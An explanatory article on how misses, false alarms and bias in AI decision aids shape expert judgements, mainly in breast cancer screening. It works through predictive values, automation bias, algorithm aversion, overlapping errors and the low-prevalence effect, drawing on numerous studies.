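# How false negatives, false positives and bias in AI tools affect expert decisions, and why the effects are hard to predict

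## What are false negatives, false positives and bias in an AI tool that advises an expert?

Doctors, judges, child-protection staff and police officers increasingly use AI tools to help them make decisions. The tool takes in a case, such as a mammogram, a defendant's record or a face from a security camera, and returns a mark on the image, a score or a candidate match. The expert weighs that output with whatever else is known and decides. Sometimes the output is wrong. Statisticians had names for the different kinds of error long before machine learning, and psychologists first studied how people respond to such errors in cockpits and control rooms.

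### Misses, false alarms and the rates built on them

A tool that gives yes-or-no answers either flags a case or doesn't, and the case either has the condition in question or lacks it, so there are four possible outcomes. The tool is correct when it flags a case that has the condition (a true positive) or doesn't flag one that lacks it (a true negative). A *false negative*, or miss, is a case that has the condition but isn't flagged. A *false positive*, or false alarm, is a case that is flagged but lacks the condition. The condition may be that a patient has a tumour, that a defendant will be arrested again, or that two photographs show the same man.

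Researchers turn these counts into rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the tool flags, and *specificity* is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. *Prevalence* is the share of all cases in which the condition is present. A radiologist looking at a flag wants to know the *positive predictive value*, which is the share of flagged cases that are real. High sensitivity and specificity do not guarantee a high positive predictive value.

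Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people, of whom 60 (0.6%) have the disease. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) gives a similar rate, 0.5%, as typical of European programmes that screen women every two years. The clinic's AI tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so it finds 54 of the 60 cases and misses 6. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,940 healthy people, which is 497 false alarms. Of its 551 flags, 54 are correct. On a test set of the same size in which half the people have the disease, the same tool would flag 4,750 people, and 4,500 of those flags would be correct.

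| | Screening clinic | Half-diseased test set |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| With the disease | 60 | 5,000 |
| Found | 54 | 4,500 |
| Missed | 6 | 500 |
| False alarms | 497 | 250 |
| Positive predictive value | 9.8% | 94.7% |

Nothing about the tool has changed between the columns. The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

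When a disease is rare, healthy people so outnumber the sick that even a small error rate among them can produce more false positives than true positives. This matters when interpreting studies, because researchers often use test sets with a higher share of disease than normal to get enough cases. Sossavi and colleagues point out that at a prevalence of 0.5%, 10,000 screens yield only about 50 cancers. Their review excluded any data set with more than 10% cancers unless the results had been reweighted to reflect a normal population.

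Accuracy is a misleading measure of the clinic's tool. The tool is right about 9,497 of the 10,000 people, or 95%, but a useless tool that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.4%. Only 6 of the 9,449 people the tool leaves unflagged are ill, about one in 1,575. A doctor who takes the absence of a flag as good news will almost never be wrong, which is partly why the six misses are so hard to catch.

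Most tools compute a score and flag a case if the score reaches a *threshold*. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but raises more false alarms. A Danish simulation in the Sossavi review paired one radiologist with the same software at two thresholds, about 9.57 and 9.71 on a scale that ends at 10, over 257,671 screens. With the lower threshold, the pair found 5.53 cancers per 1,000 women and recalled 3.36% of women for further tests. With the higher one, they found 5.13 and recalled 2.71%. The lower threshold therefore found roughly 100 more cancers and led to some 1,700 more recalls. Whether the extra cancers found justify the extra recalls is a judgement about harms that statistics can't settle. In practice, the vendor often sets the options. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports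 a test in Aberdeen of software that came with four preset thresholds, ranging from the most specific to the most sensitive.

### Bias in the tool and bias in the expert

*Bias* here means a systematic error that falls more heavily on one group or type of case than on another. If the 60 sick people in the earlier example came equally from two groups, and the tool found 29 of the 30 in one group and 25 of the 30 in the other, its overall sensitivity would still be 90%, but it would be five times as likely to miss a sick person in the second group. Only a breakdown by group reveals this, and some evaluations now include one. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, a study of 306,839 mammograms, reports its findings overall and by age, ethnicity and breast density.

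The groups can also be sets of images, such as those from a particular scanner. In Aberdeen the software marked 14.6% of examinations for recall, up from 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site. De Vries and colleagues suggest that natural variation or a software update on the mammography machines caused the increase. If the update was responsible, the extra flags came from a change in the equipment and not from any difference in the women.

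Psychologists also use "bias" to mean a tendency in human judgement, such as clinging to a first impression. An expert can have these *cognitive biases* whether or not the tool is biased. For example, a radiologist may follow a tool too readily even if its errors fall evenly on everyone, and a judge may ignore a tool that is badly skewed. From here on, "bias" alone refers to the tool, and the expert's tendencies go by their full names.

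### Where the tool sits in the work

The effect of an AI tool's error depends on who reviews the case afterwards. Breast screening shows the options most clearly, because many European programmes already have two radiologists read every mammogram and further readers arbitrate when they disagree. A tool can be used at several points in that process.

An AI tool used as *first reader* marks the image before a human sees it. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, either the AI or one of five radiologists marked suspicious spots. A second radiologist then reviewed the mammograms of all 220 women and could confirm a mark, dismiss it or add a new one. The second radiologist can therefore catch both false positives and false negatives, but the second reading is not independent because that radiologist has already seen the marks.

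As *second reader*, the tool replaces one of the two radiologists, which was the most common arrangement among the 13 studies in the Sossavi review. If the tool and the radiologist disagree, another human decides, so a false alarm from the tool gets a human check and a miss does no harm if the radiologist saw the cancer. If both overlook a cancer, it is missed, though a second radiologist might have spotted it. Some designs drop the arbitration and recall a woman if either the tool or the radiologist flags her, so no one checks a false alarm before she is recalled. In one German simulation of that rule, the recall rate rose from 13.4% to 25.5%. The clinic had an unusual population and the second figure is an upper limit, but a rise is what one would expect. A more cautious design lets the tool replace the second radiologist only when it and the first radiologist both find nothing to recall.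 A second radiologist then still reviews every suspected cancer, but not the cases where the tool and the first radiologist both missed one.

The Aberdeen service also tried the tool as an *additional reader*. Two radiologists read each mammogram as usual, and the AI's result went to human arbiters only if it called for recall and they had not. Misses by the tool cost nothing in this position, because the two human readings have already happened. False alarms cost time. The software flagged 1,345 examinations that the radiologists had passed; the arbiters recalled 55 of these women, and 11 had cancer. Fewer than 1% of the flags led to a cancer diagnosis, largely because the radiologists had already removed most of the cancers from the pool, which is the prevalence effect again. Arbiters who turned down 96% of the tool's suggestions were not being stubborn. (A few of those dismissed flags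 may yet prove right, since the three-year follow-up is still to come.)

*Triage* covers two different practices. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration created a device type for software that draws a clinician's attention to urgent scans. The order that wrote it into regulation, FDA (2020), does not allow such software to remove any case from the reading queue. If the software misses a bleed in the brain, a radiologist still reads the scan in its ordinary turn. The delay may do harm, but the radiologist has a chance to find the error.

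Other triage tools determine whether a human looks at a scan at all. A trial in Córdoba, Spain, compared ordinary double reading with a strategy that spared radiologists the scans the software rated low-risk, leaving them about a third of the examinations to read. The final analysis included 31,301 women, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the strategy raised cancer detection by 15% and recalls by nearly as much. These results are good on average, but in routine use nobody could catch a miss among the unread two-thirds until the woman developed symptoms or came back for her next screen. Some schemes also automate decisions about the highest scores. The simulation in *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*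 (2024) cleared women with a score below 3.36%, recalled those at 95.29% or above, and left the middle half to human readers. A false alarm among the highest scores would be discovered only in the follow-up tests. MASAI, a large Swedish trial, was more conservative. A radiologist saw every scan, and the software set only the number of readers, two for the highest scores and one for the rest.

Outside screening, AI tools commonly advise experts in two other ways. One is an *alert*, which interrupts an expert who is busy with something else, as when hospital software warns of a dangerous drug combination. The expert can see a false alarm and dismiss it, but repeated false alarms can lead staff to neglect real ones too, which is called *alert fatigue*. When the tool misses a danger, no alert appears, so only someone who is still watching the patient independently will notice it.

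A *risk score*, the usual form of advice in courts and child protection, gives a number and may leave the expert to choose the threshold. Two judges can then treat the same score differently, as can one judge on different days. A judge with other information can correct a score in either direction. It is harder to recognise that a score needs correcting, because a single outcome cannot refute a probability. If a defendant with a 20% risk of rearrest is arrested again, that does not prove the score was wrong.

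### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

All but the most automated of these arrangements rely on a person to notice when the machine is wrong. Engineers had assumed for decades that this would work in industrial plants, and *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983), explained why that was a poor assumption. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working, a task Bainbridge called impossible. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert the operator instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Meanwhile, the operator's own skill fades from lack of use.

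In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished *misuse* of automation, which is relying on it too much, from *disuse*, which is neglecting it. They traced disuse mostly to false alarms, which often arise because designers set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering how rare the condition is. Rarity affects warning systems in the same way as it affects medical screening.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output despite available evidence against it. The term comes from research by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleague Burdick, some of it for NASA. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA from the late 1990s, divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an *omission error*, a person fails to act because the aid gave no warning. In a *commission error*, a person acts wrongly because the aid recommended it. Both are errors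 by the person, whereas a miss or a false alarm is an error by the tool. A miss can lead to an omission error, but an alert operator may still avoid it.

One experiment in the report put 80 students through a simplified flight simulation with 100 events that called for a response. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but that their gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. For another six events, the aid gave wrong instructions that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

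Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for those without it. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the twelve it got wrong. Automation bias can therefore be strong even when the automation is a net benefit, and its presence alone is not a reason to remove a tool. The students also underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%. This is consistent with Alberdi et al. (2009), who object to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests that misplaced trust is the only cause, when there may be several.

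Radiologists have far more experience than students in a simulator, but experience does not seem to remove the problem. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that experts as well as novices monitored automation poorly, particularly when other tasks competed for their attention, and concluded that simple practice does not solve this. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, define automation bias in much the same way for AI, and add that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

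*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to discount a tool's advice, often after seeing it err, even where it is right. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies and showed that statistical rules outperformed human forecasters. A later analysis of 136 studies found an average advantage of about 10%. People still often preferred the human. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named this preference and tested one explanation for it in five experiments. In the first, 361 participants played admissions officers and predicted how well business students would do. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 predictions and saw the true results. All then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. Across the experiments, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the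 human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

The participants were students and online workers, who had no professional judgement to defend. Expertise may make the aversion worse. In a 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, cited by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who knew more about the subject relied less on a statistical rule and made poorer predictions as a result.

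## How does an AI error become an expert's error?

When an expert makes the final decision, an AI tool's wrong output does harm only if it makes the expert's decision worse. So the cases that matter are those where the expert, working alone, would have disagreed with the tool. In these cases, the tool can correct a mistake the expert would have made, or cause one the expert would have avoided.

### The arithmetic of a joint decision

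Two rates describe how experts behave in these cases. The *adoption rate* is how often experts who were wrong switch to correct AI advice. The *resistance rate* is how often experts who were right keep their answer against wrong AI advice. Ideally both would be close to 100%. Automation bias pulls the resistance rate down, and algorithm aversion pulls the adoption rate down. The tool's overall effect is then:

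net change in correct decisions = (expert wrong, AI right) × adoption rate − (expert right, AI wrong) × (1 − resistance rate)

The first bracket in each term is a number of cases. To fill it in, a researcher has to know what the expert would have decided without the tool. Few studies record this, but Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a language model that looks up passages in dermatology guidelines and a textbook and cites them to support its answer. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer with its citations, judged whether each citation supported it, and kept or changed their own answer. Nobody told them that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

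Over the 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The published counts imply this breakdown:

| Before the physician saw CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right at first | Physician right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 473 | 473 | 467 |
| Only CORA right | 171 | 0 | 110 |
| Only the physician right | 48 | 48 | 31 |
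| Both wrong | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 736 | 521 | 608 |

The physicians had 171 chances to correct a wrong answer by following CORA and took 110 of them, an adoption rate of 64.3%. In 48 cases CORA's wrong advice could have misled them, and they kept their right answer in 31, a resistance rate of 64.6%. The formula gives a net gain of 110 − 17 = 93 correct decisions. The actual gain was 87, because physicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one 23 times, and only 17 of those switches followed wrong advice. In the other 6, CORA had agreed with the physician's right answer. Weak citations may have made these physicians doubt the answer, or they may just have had second thoughts.

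Most of the gain comes from the lopsided number of chances. CORA was right far more often than the physicians, so it had more than three times as many opportunities to help as to harm. Swap the two numbers and keep the physicians' behaviour the same, and 48 chances to correct would yield about 31 corrections while 171 chances to be misled would yield about 61 reversals. The same people, relying on advice in the same way, would lose 30 correct decisions. (In reality they would probably notice that the tool was poor and trust it less.)

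The study had no group that answered each question twice without CORA's advice, so some of the gain could come from reconsidering the question. Reconsidering seems unlikely to explain much of the gain, because all 110 corrections occurred where CORA had the right answer, and participants corrected none of the 44 errors they shared with CORA. But wrong advice may have discouraged them from reconsidering those 44 answers, so these cases don't reliably show what reconsidering alone would do.

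The formula also counts every error equally. A physician who abandons a correct diagnosis lowers the total by one, whether the diagnosis was melanoma or a harmless mole. But a patient whose melanoma is missed may die, while one whose harmless mole is mistaken for melanoma may have an unnecessary biopsy. When the consequences differ this much, it makes more sense to apply the formula separately to misses and false alarms.

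### What the average conceals

The two rates of about 64% are averages over two situations in which physicians relied on CORA very differently. When physicians judged that none of CORA's citations supported its answer, they adopted correct advice only 34% of the time (17 of 50) and resisted wrong advice 92% of the time (23 of 25). When at least one citation seemed to support the answer, adoption rose to 76.9% (93 of 121) and resistance fell to 34.8% (8 of 23), with physicians giving up a correct answer in the other 15 cases.

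The table applies the physicians' rates for answers with a seemingly supportive citation to all 171 chances to correct and all 48 chances to be misled, as if every answer had come with such a citation and the physicians had always behaved the same way. It then does the same with their rates for unsupported answers.

| | Corrections | Reversals after wrong advice | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 110 | 17 | 93 |
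| Every answer seems supported | 131 | 31 | 100 |
| No answer seems supported | 58 | 4 | 54 |

Moving from the observed mix to convincing citations everywhere adds 7 correct decisions out of 736, or about one percentage point, but it nearly doubles the number of physicians misled by CORA. A hospital that tracked only average accuracy would see a slight improvement and not notice that its doctors had become much worse at catching the tool's errors. The extra corrections might still be worth it, but the hospital could judge that only if it also tracked how many physicians the tool misled.

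These figures are illustrative rather than predictive. The resistance rates come from 48 decisions, and their confidence intervals are wide: 17% to 53% when the citations appeared to support the answer, and 79% to 100% when they did not. The researchers also did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those already inclined to accept it may have read the passages generously. The researchers told them to judge support separately from whether they thought the answer was correct. That instruction helps, but it is hard to follow.

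It was reasonable for the physicians to judge CORA's answers by the evidence cited, because answers that appeared to be supported were more often right. By majority vote of the raters, CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where at least one citation supported its answer and 65.8% of those where none did. But a passage can concern the right disease or drug without containing the fact that settles the question, and Chanda and colleagues found that physicians did not reliably distinguish such passages from ones that contained it.

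### Why it matters whether the errors overlap

The formula depends on the number of cases where exactly one party is wrong, which the two error rates alone don't determine. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) illustrates this with two models that are both right 90% of the time. One fails on exactly the cases where the clinicians fail, while the other catches what they miss.

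For example, clinicians might be wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. A model that is wrong in the same 100 cases can't correct any of their errors, so its net effect is zero. A second model is wrong in a different 100 cases. If the clinicians adopt its correct advice and resist its incorrect advice at the rates in the CORA study, they will correct about 64 of their errors and change about 35 correct decisions to wrong ones, a net gain of 29 correct decisions. Clinicians who could always tell good advice from bad would gain 100. Comparing the two models' accuracy would not reveal this difference, because both are wrong in 100 cases.

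Rearranging the formula shows how much the overlap weighs:

net change = (expert errors × adoption) − (AI errors × (1 − resistance)) − (shared errors × (adoption + resistance − 1))

With the CORA rates, each additional AI error reduces the number of correct decisions by 0.35 if the number of shared errors stays the same, and each additional shared error reduces it by 0.29 if the two error totals stay the same. Overlap therefore matters nearly as much as the tool's error rate, and it matters more as experts get better at telling good advice from bad. If both rates reached 100%, only the expert's errors and the overlap would remain in the equation. If experts follow right and wrong advice equally often, the overlap term is zero. They don't benefit from the tool's errors being different from their own, because they can't tell when its advice is right.

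Experts and AI tools can be expected to make some of the same errors, because hard cases tend to be hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written versions of a program each went through a million tests. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Lesions that radiologists find difficult on mammograms are often difficult for AI too. In the CORA data, the physicians and CORA were both wrong on 44 decisions, compared with about 27 expected if their errors had been unrelated.

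Physicians and AI models make some of the same errors, but each can still often catch the other's. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, compared physicians with five language models on 2,133 written cases. Individual physicians left the correct diagnosis off their list 49% of the time, and the AI listed it in 31% to 51% of those cases, depending on the model. When a model missed the diagnosis, a physician listed it in 30% to 38% of cases. The models also agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when both were wrong, so a second model is a poorer check on the first than a doctor is.

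Combining one physician with one model did better than either alone. A scoring formula combined their diagnoses, weighting each source by its past accuracy and each diagnosis by its rank. No physician read the AI's suggestions and decided what to do with them. The results therefore show how much correct information the physician and the model have between them, but not how much of it a physician would use. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are also well behind current ones, and a model that misses fewer diagnoses leaves fewer for the physician to catch.

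*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, a more recent comparison, shows what happens to the shared errors when doctors do see the advice. It compares the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two groups of physicians, intermediate and senior, on 40 cases, and counts a group as right when more than half its members were. Before assistance, only the model was right in 13 cases, and the model and both groups were wrong in 4. With assistance, the number of cases that only the model got right fell from 13 to 4. The number that all three got wrong fell only from 4 to 3, when the senior physicians solved a case that the model had missed. Before assistance, neither group was right in any case that the model got wrong, so the comparison offers almost no evidence about whether physicians keep a right answer when the model's advice is wrong.

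Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital measure the overlap between clinicians' errors and the model's errors on its own cases before it adopts a tool. Clinicians would record their diagnosis without seeing the model's, the model would work from the same information, and evaluators would sort the cases into the four groups used above. In their worked example of 1,000 cases, only the clinicians are wrong in 8.0%, only the model is wrong in 6.0%, and both are wrong in 1.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, so the overlap is about twice what chance would produce.

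The proposal is sensible, but it requires very large samples. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if the overlap in errors might exceed 1.2 times the chance level. At the error rates in their example, a pair whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. The researchers know of no hospital that has published such a breakdown for its own cases.

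An audit of this kind also measures the AI and the clinician before they influence each other. Amoei and colleagues point to a trial by Everett and colleagues in which the AI sometimes answered after the clinician. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI gave every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. When the AI answers second, some of its agreement therefore comes from the clinician's own list, which makes it weaker confirmation than the clinician may assume.

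### Counting the same evidence twice

Even when an expert doesn't copy an AI tool, both often base their judgments on the same material. If both judgments draw on the same shadow on an X-ray, the AI's score partly repeats what the radiologist already knows. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested whether radiologists allow for this overlap. In the study, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients, sometimes with the AI's probabilities, sometimes with the patient's clinical history, and sometimes with both or neither. The AI had only the X-ray. The average opinion of five specialist chest radiologists served as the correct answer, since most of the conditions have no definitive test.

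The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average, whereas seeing the clinical history did. The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and less accurate when its probability was intermediate. The AI also improved the accuracy of radiologists who were unsure without it, and reduced the accuracy of those who were already confident that nothing was wrong.

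More information should not make an ideal reasoner worse. Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with one who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, using this model:

log-odds after seeing the AI = b × (weight of the AI's evidence) + d × (log-odds from the radiologist's own information)

The odds are the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. For the ideal reasoner, b and d are both 1, and the AI's evidence counts only to the extent that it adds to what the radiologist already knows. Unlike the ideal reasoner, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own information (b was smaller than d) and treated its prediction as if it were independent of their own reading.

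The first mistake, underweighting the AI's prediction, can't explain the losses. A radiologist who makes only this mistake adjusts in the right direction but not far enough, so the decision is never worse than it would have been without the AI. Treating the prediction as independent of the radiologist's own evidence can make the decision worse. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist sees a faint shadow that raises the probability to 30%. The AI detects the same shadow and also reports 30%. This adds no new information, so the probability should stay at 30%. But a radiologist who treats the two findings as independent and combines them using Bayes' rule will get 62%. If the radiologist orders further tests whenever the probability is above 50%, the patient will be tested because the radiologist counted the same shadow twice. Underweighting the AI as well would make the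 increase smaller but wouldn't eliminate it.

The AI's 30% in this example is a reasonable estimate from the image, and the error arises when the expert combines it with their own judgment. This is one reason a tool's accuracy is a poor guide to its effect. Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, says in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025) that developers might train AI to concentrate on information the human is not already using. Such a tool could be less accurate on its own but more useful to a radiologist. He also describes an experiment in which fact-checkers under-responded to AI too, but mainly because they overrated their own information, so the same remedy may not work in both professions.

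### Is the pair better than the better of the two?

Studies of AI assistance usually test whether experts do better with the tool than without it. A stricter test is whether the expert and the tool together beat whichever of them is better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, applied both tests to 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23.

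Humans and AI together did better than either alone when the humans were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one of the studies, people did two tasks with help from an AI that was 73% accurate. They scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews, so they would have done better to follow the AI every time. At classifying images of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

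Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. That may well be true, but part of the pattern is arithmetic. Compared with the AI alone, the pair gains each time an expert resists wrong advice and loses each time an expert refuses right advice. In the CORA study, physicians got 31 decisions right by resisting wrong advice and 61 wrong by refusing right advice. With the 6 stray reversals, they finished 36 correct decisions behind CORA, which would have scored 87.5% alone against their 82.6%. Even without the stray reversals, they would have needed an adoption rate of about 82% to match CORA while resisting wrong advice as often as they did. The more the AI outperforms the expert, the more chances the expert has to refuse right advice, and the harder it is for the pair to match the AI.

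Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked at generative AI in an almost entirely new set of 420 papers and found much the same thing. People did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the data, with only small checks by the researchers, so individual entries may contain mistakes. Still, the finding is more credible because two largely separate bodies of evidence agree.

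Neither average is much use for predicting the effect of a particular tool, because in both analyses more than 90% of the variation in results came from real differences between studies rather than chance. Findings about what helps also differ between the analyses. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis but were associated with larger gains over humans alone in the 2026 one.

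Dividing the work between the human and the AI looks more promising. In the 2026 analysis, pairs did better when each handled different parts of a task, though the studies that tried this may also have differed in other ways. Agarwal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about dividing up whole cases. Given how their radiologists used the AI, the best policy would send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. Few would go to a radiologist with AI assistance, the arrangement most hospitals buy. In court, nobody proposes letting the software pass sentence, so whether judges with the score do better than the AI alone matters less than whether they decide better with the score than without it.

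## What happens when the AI misses something?

When an AI tool misses a tumour, the radiologist sees an image with no mark on it, or with marks in the wrong places. An unmarked image could mean that the woman is healthy or that the tool has failed. A false alarm at least marks a spot that the radiologist can examine and dismiss. After a miss, the radiologist has to find the tumour without the tool's help, and several things make that harder.

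### How the tool's miss becomes the expert's

In the screening clinic described earlier, a radiologist is usually right to be reassured when the tool flags nothing, but this reassurance can mislead when there are doubtful signs. Suppose the radiologist sees a faint shadow on a woman's scan that, on its own, suggests a 10% chance of cancer, and the tool has not flagged it. Applying Bayes' rule with the tool's average sensitivity (90%) and specificity (95%) lowers the chance to 1.2%. But faint tumours are the ones a tool is most likely to miss. If it finds only half the tumours that look this faint, the correct figure is 5.5%. A radiologist who recalls anyone above 3% and relies on the average sensitivity would wrongly send this woman home.

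In that example the radiologist notices the tumour and then discounts it, but in other cases the radiologist never looks at it. Nothing in a mammogram shows that the search is complete, so radiologists have to decide when to stop, and they may stop sooner if they expect to find nothing. Incomplete search is common even without AI. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking studies in which radiologists had not looked at the area around the cancer in more than a third of their misses.

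Marks also change where people look. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reports that radiologists using AI gave more of their attention to suspicious areas and detected cancer more accurately. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that the researchers saw a possible risk of automation bias in this shift of attention. Concentrating on marked areas saves effort when the marks are right, but experiments cited in *The message matters* found that when the tumour is somewhere else, readers miss more cancers than they would with no aid.

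Some tools are used without an expert, so their errors can't mislead one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial of a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking its results. In the trial of 900 people, its sensitivity was 87.2%, so it would miss about one in eight people with the disease. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how many of them would otherwise have had an eye examination.

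Hospital alerts fall in between, because staff still see the patient. Hundreds of US hospitals deployed the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Staff can recognise sepsis without an alert, so they didn't miss every patient the model missed. But as Sánchez points out, clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they can't judge how often the model fails.

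### Why people miss rare things

Even without a tool, people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first showed it in visual search experiments. When they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

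The leading explanation is that when targets are rare, people need more evidence before calling something a target and give up searching sooner. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift towards answering "nothing there" (g = −1.80), with no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from other items. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects, which can happen when journals favour striking results. The shift was larger when participants learned after every image whether they had been right, which radiologists seldom do.

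Still, the effect seems to occur in clinics. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes an experiment in which a radiologist slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a US hospital's screening work over nine months, slowly enough to keep the share of cancers at about 1%. The hospital's radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, but it seems unlikely that the radiologists tried less hard in the clinic, where they believed the cases were real patients.

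As an AI tool gets better, its misses become rarer, and people are worst at finding things that are rare. In the example clinic, one person in 167 has the disease, but only one in 1,575 of the people the tool doesn't flag has it. How much worse people perform at such low rates is uncertain, because few of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled tested rates below 1%.

If AI removed the low-risk scans, cancer would instead become more prevalent among the scans left for radiologists, but only slightly, Wolfe told Diagnostic Imaging (2025). If 0.4% of women have cancer, removing half the scans would at most double the rate to 0.8%. He thought it would be worth finding out whether radiologists behave as if the remaining scans were much riskier than that.

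### Experiments with known misses

The clearest early evidence comes from *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004). CAD was an earlier generation of software that marked suspicious parts of a mammogram. To study what readers do when it fails, the researchers assembled 60 cases, including 30 cancers, and deliberately chose 20 of the cancers because the software had missed them. It had placed no marks on 9 of these and had marked only the wrong places on the other 11. Twenty British film readers who had used the software in an earlier trial read the cases with its output. Nobody told them that it would perform much worse this time.

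These readers recalled only 52% of the cancers. The cancers might just have been hard to see, so the researchers recruited 19 other readers to review the same films without the software. This second group recalled 68% of the cancers.

| What the software did | Cancers | Recalled by readers with CAD | Recalled by readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other places | 11 | 53% | 66% |
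| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |

The gap is widest where the software marked nothing, as one would expect if readers took the absence of marks as a sign that there was no cancer. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films, but the gap remains when they are excluded, with figures of 33% and 54% for unmarked cancers.

The size of the effect is less certain than the table suggests, because the researchers added the second group only after seeing the first results and so couldn't assign readers to groups at random. The readers without CAD also did 9 points better on the cancers the software had marked correctly, even though those marks should have helped the other group. That difference could be due to chance. But if it means that the second group was more skilled or more willing to recall patients, a fairer estimate of the harm is about 16 points for unmarked cancers and only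 4 for cancers where the marks were elsewhere.

The readers' trust in unmarked films had been reasonable. In the earlier trial's test sets, between one in twelve and one in four unmarked cases had cancer. In the new set, one in three did, and many readers didn't notice the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same share of cancers as before, and five thought its marks had been more useful than before.

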